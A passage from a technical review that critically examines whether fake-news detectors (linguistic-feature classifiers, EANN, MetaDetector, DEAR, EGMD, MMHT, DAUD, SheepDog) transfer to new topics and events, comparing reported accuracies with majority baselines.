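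The average conceals large differences between features. A detector using readability alone scored 91% on politics and 90% on technology, but 53% on business and 51% on sport, where it labelled most articles fake. The LIWC detector's scores varied less, from 62% to 76%. Even so, this comparison suggests that a detector can stay accurate on a new topic when the same process produces the false texts. A new event may be more like the sixth topic than the other dataset if much the same people are spreading falsehoods, but different people or a different platform would make it more like the other dataset.

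Later detectors improved the cross-dataset scores only slightly. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2020) and *SGG* (2020) both compare their results with an earlier classifier that scored 52% when trained on the crowdworker dataset and tested on celebrity news, and 65% in reverse. The first reports 54.3% and 68.5%. SGG, a detector built on the rewriting tool Spinbot, the grammar checker Grammarly and numerical representations of words, reached 56% and 70%. Detectors thus seem to transfer better from real tabloid falsehoods to the crowdworkers' inventions than in the other direction.

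Pérez-Rosas and colleagues also asked two volunteers to judge the articles. The volunteers had heard of fewer than 5% of the stories and received no training on either dataset. They were right about 71% and 70% of the crowdworker texts, and 80% and 77% of the celebrity articles. Two readers are too few for a firm comparison, but their performance shows that the texts contained clues that readers could use without training on either dataset. Some of those clues may have been about how plausible a story was.

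In *Sources Matter*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Wang (2021) made a broader comparison with nine datasets of real and fake news. Wang trained detectors on each dataset and tested them on all the others, using four kinds of features separately. The figures below average the published accuracies over the nine same-dataset tests and the 72 cross-dataset tests.

| Features | Same dataset | Other datasets |
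|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 75.1% | 53.7% |
| Parts of speech | 68.4% | 54.5% |
| Readability | 67.1% | 51.7% |
| Word categories (LIWC) | 64.5% | 51.5% |
| Majority baseline | 55.0% | 55.0% |

On average, none of the features beat the majority baseline on an unfamiliar dataset. GossipCop makes the result look worse, because 76% of its articles are real, while most of the other datasets are nearly balanced. Without the tests on GossipCop, word frequencies and parts of speech each average only 55%, against a baseline of 52%. Parts of speech lose less accuracy than word frequencies, as expected of a feature that does not record an article's topic, but their accuracy is lower to begin with.

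Some pairs of datasets also showed better transfer than the averages suggest. A detector trained on the parts of speech in PolitiFact articles reached 77% on the engagement-based election articles (baseline 52%) and 71% on Horne and Adalı's other set (baseline 50%). It was no better than the baseline on news about the Syrian war and far below it on GossipCop. The successful pairs all concern US politics, mostly around the same election. They may share publishers and events, so they are weak evidence of transfer to new events.

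Some detectors that appear to transfer well do no better than labeling every article real. A detector trained on the word frequencies of the celebrity stories from Pérez-Rosas and colleagues correctly classified 75.4% of GossipCop articles. Labeling every article real would give 76.0%, though Wang treats the result as good transfer. Training on GossipCop and testing on the celebrity stories did show transfer, with 74% accuracy against a baseline of 50%, although both datasets relied on the same fact-checking site. A LIWC detector trained on the ISOT dataset scored 76.0% on GossipCop and 57.6% on PolitiFact, exactly the share of real articles in each, so it had probably labeled every article real.

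Wang's readability findings also need care, because the Flesch reading-ease scores probably reflect article length. Wang removed non-text characters and joined each article into a single string before scoring it, so the formula probably treated a whole article as one sentence. Fake articles scored as easier to read in six of the nine datasets, and the size of the difference almost exactly matches the difference in word count. They scored as harder to read in ISOT, probably because its fake articles are longer than its real ones. The Coleman–Liau index, which depends largely on word length, shows a clear difference in only two datasets, and in both the real articles were harder to read.

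### Features chosen to survive a change of topic

Castelo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by ignoring an article's topic. Their detector used parts of speech, LIWC categories, readability and features of the web page, such as the number of advertisements and whether the page named an author. They compared it with a version of the detector from Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, which also uses words and word pairs. The table gives each detector's accuracy on its own dataset and after the change of topic.

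| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Own dataset | New topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-independent | Celebrity | Election | 73% | 70% |
| Topic-independent | Election | Celebrity | 86% | 63% |
| With words | Celebrity | Election | 73% | 59% |
| With words | Election | Celebrity | 81% | 59% |

The celebrity dataset was almost evenly divided before the researchers removed duplicates, so its baseline should be close to 50%. They give no class shares for the election articles, so it is unclear how much better 70% is than the baseline. That 70% is also well below the 86% that the same features reached after training on election articles. Still, the topic-independent detector did better than the other detector in both directions, by 11 points and 4 points. This is one of the clearer positive results for linguistic features, although the web-page features, which reached 68% on the celebrity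 articles when used alone, may account for some of it.

Castelo and colleagues also tested whether their detector still worked as the news changed over time. They collected 14,240 political news pages from 2013 to 2018, trained on one year at a time and tested on each of the others. New topics appeared during this period. Donald Trump, for example, was hardly a political topic in 2013 but dominated the news in 2016. The topic-independent detector outperformed the one that used words as features, whichever year they trained on.

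This experiment tests the detector on events absent from its training data, but on sites that also appear in that data. The researchers sampled 32 pages per site for each available year and labelled every page by its site's reputation. A detector could therefore succeed in 2018 by recognising the layout or house style of a site from its 2013 training data. The tests also ran backwards in time, for example training on 2018 pages and testing on 2013 pages. The researchers selected their features using pages from all six years, which would be impossible for an event that had not yet happened. The similar test by Verhoeven and colleagues, described earlier, found a clear drop in performance between years.

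A simpler approach is to discard the linguistic features that do not seem to help. *Towards universal methods for fake news detection* (2022) reports that classifiers performed much worse when moved between five public datasets. Selecting features recovered 4% on average across all pairs of training and test datasets, while the best technique for adapting a classifier to its target dataset recovered 3%. Both gains are small compared with the losses in the other cross-dataset tests. The study tested transfer between datasets but did not separately test unseen events.

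Linguistic features may be more useful when added to a language model. Merenda and Gómez Pérez gave the language model RoBERTa extra inputs for emotions, personality traits, hate speech, extremist narratives, sentiment and readability. On four tasks with full training data, this raised average macro F1 only from 78.4% to 79.5%. The gain was larger on five other tasks with little training data.

| Labelled examples from the new task | Without extra features | With extra features |
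|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| 25 | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| 50 | 67.1% | 73.3% |

The task most like a new event was finding false claims in 260 tweets about COVID-19, of which 37 contained one. With 10 or 25 labelled tweets, both versions scored about 46%, the score a program would get by never flagging a false claim. With 50, the version with extra features reached 71.5% and the other stayed at 45.9%. A random sample of 50 would contain only about seven false claims, so much of the difference could be due to chance. Merenda and Gómez Pérez also had labelled examples from the new task, so their result suggests that linguistic features help a detector adapt once fact-checkers have produced a few dozen verdicts, which is later than the first hours of an event.

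Raza and colleagues go further and argue that misinformation is fundamentally linguistic. In their view, the same persuasive patterns recur in health, politics and science. These include hedged assertions, invented citations, emotional exaggeration, false balance between experts and fringe views, questions that assume a false premise, and hints that one thing caused another because it came first. The last pattern concerns causal reasoning as much as wording, so style-based and reasoning-based signals sometimes overlap.

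Raza and colleagues trained language models on false claims paired with corrections, mixed with a much larger number of ordinary questions and truthful answers. After training on false health claims only, a model rejected 84.2% of new false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Before training, the four models in the study had rejected an average of 45.8% of a mixed set of false claims. This suggests some transfer between subjects, and more than the researchers predicted, since they write elsewhere in the paper that training only on health misinformation will not protect against political falsehoods.

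The experiment does not establish that linguistic patterns caused the improvement. The test measured only how often models rejected false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. Every claim in training was also false, so a model might have become more likely to reject anything phrased as a claim. It might also have made better use of facts it had already learned. Testing the model on true claims with similar wording would help distinguish these explanations. The held-out claims came from new subjects, but the experiment did not test events that began after the models' training.

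### Language models judging unfamiliar genres

A large language model can judge articles without labelled examples, so it has no labelled dataset to overfit. It may still have learned from its general training that some genres are unreliable. Lai asked four models to judge real articles from GossipCop using the text alone. Of these articles, 1,421 were celebrity gossip and 379 were hard news.

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly labeled 17.5% of the real gossip as fake, compared with 7.4% of the real hard news. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors, with no meaningful difference between the genres. Newer models have since replaced all four, but these results show that models judging text without evidence don't inevitably mislabel real gossip more often than real hard news.

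A model can raise few false alarms and still miss many fakes. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment articles. Averaged with its accuracy on real gossip, this gives a balanced accuracy of 67%, which some older classifiers matched or exceeded across datasets. The model was also inconsistent. When Lai repeated the question for the 249 real gossip articles the model had called fake, it changed its answer on 94.

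Wording alone does not seem to explain the mistakes. Rewriting gossip as sober news had little consistent effect. Lai also read the models' stated reasons for 85 of the mistakes. In 29 cases the reason was that a claim about someone's private life could not be verified, in 21 it was that entertainment journalism is unreliable in general, and in six it was both. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of 155 errors, with no detectable drop in the share of fakes it caught, but the same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.2.

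This replicates the difficulty with entertainment news but doesn't test the models on new events. The GossipCop collection dates from 2018 or earlier, so the stories, or the site's verdicts on them, may have been in the models' training data.

### When the label belongs to the outlet

Many of these datasets label articles by publisher, so detectors can use the shortcut described earlier. In ISOT, all the real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Wang's word-frequency detector reached 98.9% accuracy on ISOT, but between 31% and 77% on the other eight datasets. The best of those eight results was on Horne and Adalı's political articles, which they had also chosen by outlet, using established news organisations and known fake-news sites. The contrast between professional and amateur prose may have carried over from ISOT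 to their dataset, so good performance on a new dataset doesn't prove that a detector has learned anything about falsehood.

The crowdworker dataset has a similar flaw even though the researchers controlled its topics. Journalists wrote all the real excerpts and crowdworkers wrote all the fakes, so a detector could learn to tell the two groups of writers apart. This may be one reason the detector transferred so well between topics.

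Labelling by outlet also mislabels individual articles. Of the 749 articles with factual content from partisan publishers that Potthast and colleagues studied, 458 (61%) were mostly true. A dataset that labelled these publishers as fake would have mislabelled all 458, and a detector that repeated those errors would have been scored as correct.

Stylistic cues performed poorly in two of the datasets, where true and false articles came from the same range of outlets: the partisan articles from Potthast and colleagues, and FA-KES, which contains reports on the Syrian war from outlets aligned with different factions. Its compilers checked the reports against a database of casualties. The false reports often differ from true ones only in details such as the date, place or weapon. A wrong date barely changes the wording, though a casualty record can expose it. Even when trained on FA-KES itself,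 Wang's four detectors scored between 40% and 52%, against a baseline of 53%.

Some evidence does suggest that invention can affect a professional's style. In *The Language of Fake News* (2023), Grieve and Woodfield held the writer and newspaper constant by studying Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter who fabricated stories. Blair's real articles were denser in information and written with more conviction than his fabricated ones. But he knew which stories he had invented and had done less reporting for them, which isn't true of someone who repeats a rumour in good faith. When Velutharambath and colleagues compared many writers working under the same conditions, the usual linguistic cues had almost no connection with deception.

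A convincing test of whether linguistic features transfer would need true and false reports from the same outlets or kinds of users, about an event absent from the training data. It would also need to keep some of those outlets out of the training data, so that the detector could not improve its score by recognising them.

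## Training detectors to ignore which event a post is about

Castelo and colleagues chose features they expected to still work when the topic changed. A detector can also learn such features. It trains on posts from several events, and the training procedure penalises any feature that reveals which event a post came from. The remaining features are common to all the events, so they may also work on a new event.

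### How EANN removes event-specific features

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) brought this approach to fake-news detection in *EANN*, using a detector with three parts. They thought it was difficult to choose linguistic features by hand because linguistic patterns depend heavily on the event.

The first is a feature extractor, which turns a post into a list of numbers. For text, it uses filters that each score every run of a few consecutive words, and it keeps only the highest score from each filter, wherever in the post it occurs. In the post about the burst dam, a filter that responds to alarming phrases might give "water is POISONED" a score of 0.9 and every other phrase less, so the filter's value for the post would be 0.9. EANN processes any attached picture with an existing image-recognition network.

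The second part, a fake-news classifier, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the post is fake. Its loss, L_d, measures how far its estimates are from the correct labels.

The third part, the event discriminator, uses the same numbers to predict which event the post is about. If its loss, L_e, is low, the numbers still contain information about the event.

The feature extractor has to make the first loss small and the second one large, so training adjusts it to minimise

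L_d − λL_e

where λ sets the importance of hiding the event. Wang and colleagues set it to 1. Meanwhile, training adjusts the discriminator to make L_e small, so the two parts work against each other.

A component called a gradient reversal layer makes this possible in a single training run. A gradient gives the rate at which a loss changes as a setting in the network increases, and training normally moves the setting in the direction that reduces the loss. The reversal layer sits between the extractor and the discriminator. It passes the features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back. For a setting θ in the extractor and a step size η, the update is

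new θ = θ − η × (gradient of L_d − λ × gradient of L_e)

Suppose the two gradients are 0.3 and 0.5, η is 0.01 and λ is 1. The setting rises by 0.002, whereas without the discriminator it would have fallen by 0.003. The rise makes the classifier slightly worse on the old events but hides the event better from the discriminator.

The classifier's loss favours features that separate fake posts from real ones in the training events, and the discriminator's loss removes features that identify those events. Neither loss measures whether the remaining features still separate fake posts from real ones in a new event.

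### What MetaDetector adds

Ding and colleagues built MetaDetector from the same three parts, using text alone. They trained it on labeled posts from one old event and unlabeled posts from one new event, so its event discriminator only has to distinguish between those two events.

MetaDetector's extractor has 80 filters, 20 for each phrase length from one to four words, and condenses their scores into 32 numbers. It discards the position of each phrase, so it can barely represent whether one half of a post follows from the other. It therefore transfers mostly information about words and short phrases, which fits the description of its meta-knowledge as linguistic.

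The main addition is a second discriminator, which decides how much each old post should count. Let G(x) be its estimate of the probability that post x comes from the old event. The weight of the post is

w = 1 − G(x)

Old posts count for more when they resemble posts from the new event. If posts with features like those of x are three times as common in the old event as in the new one, the ideal discriminator gives G(x) = 0.75 and x has a weight of 0.25. If they are equally common in both, the weight is 0.5.

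The first discriminator also estimates this probability, but Ding and colleagues did not use its estimate to set the weights. The weights enter its loss, so its best estimate would no longer reflect how common the features are in each event. The second discriminator trains on unweighted posts and does not influence the feature extractor.

The combined loss is

L = L_y + μL_w − λL_e

Here L_y is the classifier's error on the old posts, L_w is the second discriminator's error, and L_e is the first discriminator's error. The weights apply to the old posts in L_y and L_e. Ding and colleagues set both μ and λ to 1.

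MetaDetector, trained on the second Weibo cluster with COVID-19 as the new event, generally gave high weights to posts about viruses and low weights to posts about diet. The weighting seems to select old posts partly by subject. It never uses the labels, so a post can get a high weight even if it contains no useful clue to falsity. The weighting may still help when the share of false posts differs between the old and new events, because whichever kind of post, true or false, is over-represented in the old event tends to get lower weights.

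### Negative transfer

Negative transfer happens when knowledge from an old event makes a detector worse on a new one. Matching the features of two events can cause it, for example when sensational wording marks false posts in one event and true posts in the other.

Ding and colleagues looked for negative transfer by comparing each method with a Text-CNN, a detector with the same kind of filters but no event discriminator. MetaDetector beat the Text-CNN on all six Weibo transfers, but a version of EANN without its image component did worse than the Text-CNN on two. This version of EANN reached 65.2% accuracy when trained on the second cluster and tested on the first, compared with 69.7% for the Text-CNN. It reached 76.3% when trained on the third cluster and tested on the second, compared with 78.7% for the Text-CNN.

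The weights are meant to reduce negative transfer, but MetaDetector uses them only when the distance between the two events' features is at least 0.8. Below that, every old post gets a weight of 1, because Ding and colleagues found that weighting could weaken useful features when events were already similar. On Weibo, the distance exceeded 0.8 in the four transfers involving the second cluster. MetaDetector beat text-only EANN by an average of 4.2 percentage points on those four and by 1.2 points on the other two, as one would expect if the weights help.

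The Twitter results do not fit this explanation. The largest distance between any two Twitter events was 0.64, so every weight should have been 1. Ding and colleagues describe text-only EANN as MetaDetector without the weighting, and they used the same network settings for both, so the two should have been equivalent here. But MetaDetector scored higher on all six Twitter transfers, by an average of 3.1 points. Some other difference in training or implementation must explain this, and it may also explain part of the gain on Weibo.

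### Accuracy compared with always giving one label

Ding and colleagues ran six transfers among three Weibo clusters and six among three Twitter events from PHEME: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the unrest in Ferguson and the Sydney siege. Each event served as the old event for the other two. On Weibo, MetaDetector averaged 74.80% accuracy and text-only EANN averaged 71.59%. On Twitter, MetaDetector averaged 72.19% and EANN 69.08%.

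For each Twitter transfer, the detectors trained on 800 labelled tweets from the old event and 800 unlabelled tweets from the new one. When Ferguson was the new event, those 800 unlabelled tweets were 70% of its 1,143 tweets. Each test set had 200 to 300 tweets, so a single accuracy score has a standard error of about 3 points, roughly the size of the average gain over EANN.

The table compares these results with the majority baseline, calculated from the paper's counts of real and fake posts. Each accuracy is the average over the two old events used for training.

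| New event | Majority baseline | Text-only EANN | MetaDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 78.0% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| Ferguson | 75.2% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| Sydney siege | 57.2% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| Weibo cluster 1 | 65.9% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| Weibo cluster 2 | 75.3% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| Weibo cluster 3 | 62.5% | 67.6% | 70.6% |

Ding and colleagues do not state whether their test samples kept each event's proportions of real and false tweets. If the samples did, a program that labelled every tweet "real" would have beaten MetaDetector on Charlie Hebdo and Ferguson. Its average accuracy over the six Twitter transfers would have been 70.1%, higher than EANN's and only 2 points below MetaDetector's. MetaDetector may still have learned something useful, since a detector can catch many rumours and still lose accuracy by flagging true reports. But the paper gives only accuracy for these transfers,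 so readers cannot tell whether it did.

The results for the Sydney siege and Weibo are better evidence of transfer. MetaDetector beat the majority baseline on all six Weibo transfers. After training on the first cluster, where 34% of posts are fake, it reached 82.7% accuracy on the second, where 75% are fake. Labelling every post real, as most posts in the first cluster are, would have scored 25%. However, the error bound for differing label shares implies that either the detector misclassified at least 24% of posts in the first cluster or its features did not match perfectly across the two clusters.

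These experiments still say little about falsehood on Twitter, where the "fake" class consists of PHEME rumours, many of which proved true.

### False posts about COVID-19

Ding and colleagues also applied detectors trained on the Weibo clusters to COVID-19 posts, and here they reported precision and recall. MetaDetector reached 84.0% accuracy after training on the first cluster. It recognised 98.6% of the real posts but caught only 13.6% of the false ones. From these figures it is possible to recover the share r of real posts in the test:

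0.986r + 0.136(1 − r) = 0.840

This gives r = 0.83, so always answering "real" would have scored about 83%. In a test of 600 posts, about 103 would be false. MetaDetector would catch 14 of them, miss 89 and wrongly flag seven real posts.

| | EANN, from cluster 1 | MetaDetector, from cluster 1 | EANN, from cluster 2 | MetaDetector, from cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 84.7% |
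| False posts caught | 25.2% | 13.6% | 14.6% | 27.2% |
| F1, false posts | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.378 |
| Macro F1 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

After training on the first cluster, MetaDetector was more accurate than EANN but caught about half as many false posts. After training on the second, it did better than EANN on every measure in the table, though it still missed nearly three quarters of the false posts. The distance between events was above the threshold only in the second case, so these results are some further evidence that the weights help.

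The third cluster's apparently much better result, 86.9% accuracy with 81.1% of false posts caught, is not comparable with the other two because the published precision and recall imply that only about 57% of the posts in that test were real. Comparisons with other methods have the same problem. For example, the figures for the plain Text-CNN trained on the first cluster imply that 60% of its test posts were real, so its lower accuracy of 71.0% is not evidence that MetaDetector's transfer method worked better.

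Ding and colleagues suggest that MetaDetector gave more weight to real news because real COVID-19 posts outnumber fake ones by about five to one. This explanation is plausible, and the emphasis on real news is a serious weakness in a tool meant to find fake posts.

### Training without posts from the new event

MetaDetector needs posts from the new event and has to be retrained each time an event begins. Pu, Wu and colleagues tried to avoid both requirements in *DEAR* (2025). They assumed that an article contains information related to its authenticity and information specific to its event, and that only the first kind should affect the verdict.

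DEAR encodes each article with BERT and passes the result to two branches, one that learns to predict whether the article is fake and one that learns to predict which event it is about. To separate the two kinds of features, training combines the authenticity features of one article with the event features of another, chosen at random. The first branch must still classify the original article correctly. If its prediction for an article about a flood depended on the word "dam", for example, mixing in event features from an article about an election would disrupt it.

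A second training phase removes as much information about the event as possible from the authenticity branch's features, and as much information about authenticity as possible from the event branch's features. At test time, DEAR uses only the authenticity branch.

Pu and colleagues trained on three PHEME events and tested on a fourth. In the table, RoBERTa has no special method for transfer. MDDA, an earlier method, separates content from style and uses only the style features.

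| Held-out event | Majority baseline | EANN | RoBERTa | MDDA | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 75.2% | 75.2% | 76.3% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| Charlie Hebdo | 78.0% | 78.6% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| Sydney siege | 57.2% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 81.5% |
| Ottawa shooting | 52.8% | 70.1% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 80.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.0% improvement in accuracy over MDDA. This is the relative gain on one event, the Sydney siege, where accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points. The average gain over the four events was 2.8 points.

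DEAR beats the majority baseline on all four events, and by more than 20 points on two of them. Ferguson remains difficult. If F1 refers to the real class, EANN's accuracy and F1 there are exactly what a program would get by calling every tweet real. DEAR's scores would then imply that it caught about 20% of the Ferguson rumours, compared with 68% to 89% in the other three events.

These results show that clues to whether a report is an unconfirmed rumour can transfer between violent breaking-news events without using any posts from the new event. MDDA's average of 78.7% suggests that features meant to capture style can account for much of this performance. However, the labels are no reason to equate DEAR's "authenticity" features with truth, since those features could include hedging phrases.

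Pu and colleagues also chose two settings of the method by comparing accuracies on Ferguson and GossipCop, both of which served as held-out tests. The test labels may therefore have influenced the results, although no articles from either test were used for training.

DEAR did less well on a new topic. Pu and colleagues tested it on each of PolitiFact, GossipCop and a collection of COVID-19 tweets after training it on the other two. Accuracy was 70.0% on PolitiFact and 63.4% on GossipCop, against majority baselines of 55.7% and 50.3%. It was 66.3% on the COVID-19 tweets, but the class balance of that test set is uncertain. Real tweets make up 78% of the collection, and the published accuracy and F1 could not both occur with that share if F1 refers to either class alone. RoBERTa was 1 to 11 points less accurate than DEAR on the three topics.

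### Sharing a starting point or a verdict

*Learning to Detect Few-Shot-Few-Clue Misinformation* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats each topic as a separate task and finds initial settings from which a detector can adapt to a new topic using a handful of labelled examples, such as five. How far the detector moves from these settings depends on how similar the topics are. The relation between wording and falsehood can therefore change from one topic to the next, which a fixed set of shared features does not allow. But the method requires fact-checkers to have already reached a few verdicts on the new topic.

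Feng and colleagues' 2026 detector, EGMD, judges posts with text and images. It trains one "student" classifier per topic and penalises differences between the students' estimates for the same post. The students also learn to reproduce the features and estimates of a larger "teacher" network, which adjusts for differences between topics. This process, called mutual distillation, treats whatever leads all the students to the same verdict as common to all topics.

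EGMD needs no unlabelled posts from a new event, but its main tests do not include a new event. Every topic in the test data also appears in the labelled training data. On Weibo21, a nine-topic Weibo collection, its accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 51.1% for the majority baseline.

Feng and colleagues also built a rebalanced version of the dataset in which the largest topic has only 1.27 times as many items as the smallest, compared with 11 times in the original. Accuracy rose to 92.8%, and error rates differed less between topics. They interpret this as evidence that unequal topic sizes cause much of the difference in error rates.

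The rebalancing did not equalise the labels, though. In the new version, only 20% of science items are fake, compared with 57% of health items. The share of military items that are fake fell from 65% to 24%, so the rebalancing changed the mix of labels as well as the size of the topics. EGMD's accuracy is still well above the majority baseline. In science, for example, it scored 95.8%, while calling every item real would score 79.8%.

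A harder test was to train EGMD on the older Weibo collection and evaluate it on Weibo21. Its accuracy was 79.4%, the best of the four methods compared and 28 points above the baseline, but 12 points lower than after training on Weibo21 itself. Eight of the nine topics are the same in both collections, so new subject matter is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

### "Contextual logic" as a shared feature

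Two other recent methods come closer to the suggestion that logic might transfer. *A Macro- and Micro-Hierarchical Transfer Learning Framework for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first, MMHT, which is designed to separate features twice. It first picks out the features that help to tell fake news from real news, then divides those into features shared between topics and features specific to one topic.

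The order matters because a feature can be common to all topics and still be useless for detecting fake articles. The researchers give article structure as an example, since fake articles often imitate the structure of real ones. They classify specialist vocabulary as topic-specific, and "contextual logic" (whether the parts of an article are consistent with each other) as both shared and useful.

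Their examples do not make a strong case for this. One is a fake story about the actor Tom Cruise and his daughter. An unnamed insider explains why the two have no public contact, and the article later mentions that Cruise has never given a reason. The researchers call this a contradiction, but an insider could know a reason that Cruise has never stated.

Nothing in MMHT's training procedure refers to logic either. The model learns from fake and real labels, topic labels and a requirement to preserve the information in the original text. Its features might reflect consistency, but they might equally reflect tone or particular publishers' habits. When the researchers removed the step that separates useful features from useless ones, the F1 of the text-only version fell from 90.6% to 87.9% on PolitiFact and from 77.8% to 76.0% on GossipCop. The step therefore improves detection, but these results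 don't show which features it isolates.

MMHT also uses the history of people who reposted an article. About 40,000 users in the data had engaged with both political and celebrity news, and their behaviour gives the detector another link between the topics. In the original experiments, the training data included both topics, so the high scores do not measure transfer to an unseen topic.

The follow-up, *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), does measure this. It introduced DAUD, which uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to assess each article's sentiment, structure, logical consistency and source credibility. The model also writes a profile of each user, predicts which articles that user would repost, and revises the profile when the predictions are wrong. It then generates more reposts and comments that fit the profile. DAUD treats both the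 article qualities and the habits of users who follow more than one topic as shared across domains.

The researchers tested the same detectors with and without training data from the target topic. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake article as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50% regardless of the share of fake articles, so a detector can't improve its AUC by favouring the more common label.

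| Target topic | EANN, seen | EANN, unseen | MMHT, seen | MMHT, unseen | DAUD, seen | DAUD, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 66.8% | 53.7% | 97.7% | 78.1% | 98.2% | 79.2% |
| Entertainment | 70.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 75.4% |
| COVID-19 | 68.2% | 56.8% | 95.3% | 70.2% | 96.2% | 74.1% |

DAUD and MMHT both do much better than guessing on unseen topics, so their advantage does not depend on class balance. But DAUD scores 20 points lower on average when the target topic is absent from training, while it beats MMHT on unseen topics by an average of only 2.5 points. EANN is barely better than guessing on unseen political news.

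In these tests, DAUD's training data included no articles from the target topic, labelled or unlabelled. But DAUD also used reposts and comments on the articles it classified, which would be scarce in the first minutes of an event. GPT-4o-mini's training data included text written after many of these stories appeared, so the model may have already learned some of the verdicts.

The experiment cannot establish how much the judgements of logical consistency contributed, because the researchers removed them together with everything else GPT-4o-mini supplied, including its assessments of sentiment, structure and sources, the user profiles and the invented comments. Performance on unseen topics then fell by 4% to 7%. It fell by 9% to 10% when they removed the part of the detector that finds shared features and combines the text with user behaviour.

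## Experiments that change the style and keep the facts

It is hard to tell why a detector does badly on a new topic, because vocabulary, names, sources and tone all change together. High scores on ordinary tests can also mislead. *Capturing the Style of Fake News* (2020) found that a classifier can score well by recognising sources from its training data.

To isolate the effect of tone, researchers change the wording of an article, keep its claims, and compare a detector's verdicts on the two versions. Suppose a detector labels a post about a flood false and a calmer version true. Both versions make nearly the same claims, so the wording must have changed the verdict. Researchers can also make true articles sensational and false ones sober, which reverses the relation between style and falsehood while everything else stays the same. A new event can cause the same reversal.

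This reasoning holds only if the rewrite preserves the facts and doesn't confuse the detector simply by being unfamiliar. Preserving the facts is difficult. Even the calm flood post is slightly weaker than the original, since it replaces "poisoned" with "contamination". Unfamiliarity is a concern because language models write most of these versions, and a detector trained on human prose might do worse on any machine-written text. Researchers can check for this by giving a model an unrelated task on the same rewrites, such as naming each article's topic. If it does that equally badly, the problem isn't specific to judging truth.

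### SheepDog

*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested 13 detectors on balanced sets of real and fake articles from PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN (Labeled Unreliable News), whose fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. GPT-3.5 rewrote the real test articles in the style of a tabloid and the fake ones in the style of a mainstream news organisation. The table gives macro F1 before and after rewriting. RoBERTa and SheepDog (the paper's own detector) were trained on labelled articles from each dataset, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-13B judged the articles without such training.

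| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

The paper's headline decline of up to 38% is LLaMA2-13B's 38-point fall on LUN. The ten existing detectors trained on the datasets lost 13 to 32 points on LUN, 9 to 15 on PolitiFact and only 3 to 6 on GossipCop.

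Random guessing would score about 50 on these balanced sets. RoBERTa therefore lost almost all of its advantage over guessing on LUN, but kept most of it on GossipCop. The same model rewrote both sets of articles, so unfamiliar machine prose can't fully explain the collapse on LUN. The small loss on GossipCop does not show that RoBERTa was checking facts there, because it could have been relying on celebrities' names or the stories' subjects, which the rewriting kept.

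The choice of tabloid made a large difference. On LUN, RoBERTa scored 52 to 54 when the real articles imitated the National Enquirer and 68 to 69 when they imitated The Sun. Whether the fake articles imitated CNN or The New York Times changed its score by only about a point. The style of the real articles clearly mattered too for RoBERTa on LUN, although people usually describe this kind of attack as making fake news look reputable.

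Wu and colleagues designed SheepDog to give the same verdict whatever an article's tone. GPT-3.5 produces two new versions of each training article, one that sounds reliable and one that sounds unreliable. A RoBERTa model then trains on all three versions to minimise

L = L_style + L_news + L_attr

L_news is the usual penalty for misclassifying the original article. L_style penalises differences between the model's predictions for the original and for the rewrites, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the model gives the original a 90% chance of being fake. Measured from the original, the divergence is only 0.01 for a rewrite given an 85% chance, but 0.55 for one given a 40% chance. The reported penalty is the average over the two rewrites.

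SheepDog learns to predict an article's label and, through L_attr, any reasons for doubting it. For each fake training article, GPT-3.5 selects these reasons from four problems: a lack of credible sources, conflict with reputable sources, false or misleading information, and biased opinion.

Nearly all of SheepDog's gain on restyled articles came from the consistency training. Without the rewrites, its F1 on the restyled LUN articles fell from 85.6 to 53.3, about the same as RoBERTa's. Without the reasons, it fell only to 84.8, and the losses on the other two datasets were also below one point. These results only weakly support adding reasons of this kind, although GPT-3.5 chose them from the article and its own knowledge, without looking anything up.

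SheepDog also scored 11 points higher than RoBERTa on the original LUN articles. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LUN having different publishers in its training and test sets, so learning a publisher's habits doesn't help on the test. If so, the gain is good evidence that ignoring style helps with transfer. But they also describe their split of LUN as random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets.

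GPT-3.5 checked whether the facts had survived by summarising the central claim of one version and assessing whether the other version supported it. The other version did so in 86% to 89% of cases. This check covered rewrites in an objective tone, not the tabloid versions used in the attack, and GPT-3.5 had also produced the rewrites. Changing the tone can also change the content. In one published example, photographs of someone "smoking marijuana" became photographs of the person "allegedly smoking marijuana", which is a more cautious claim.

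### Confidence in the wrong verdict

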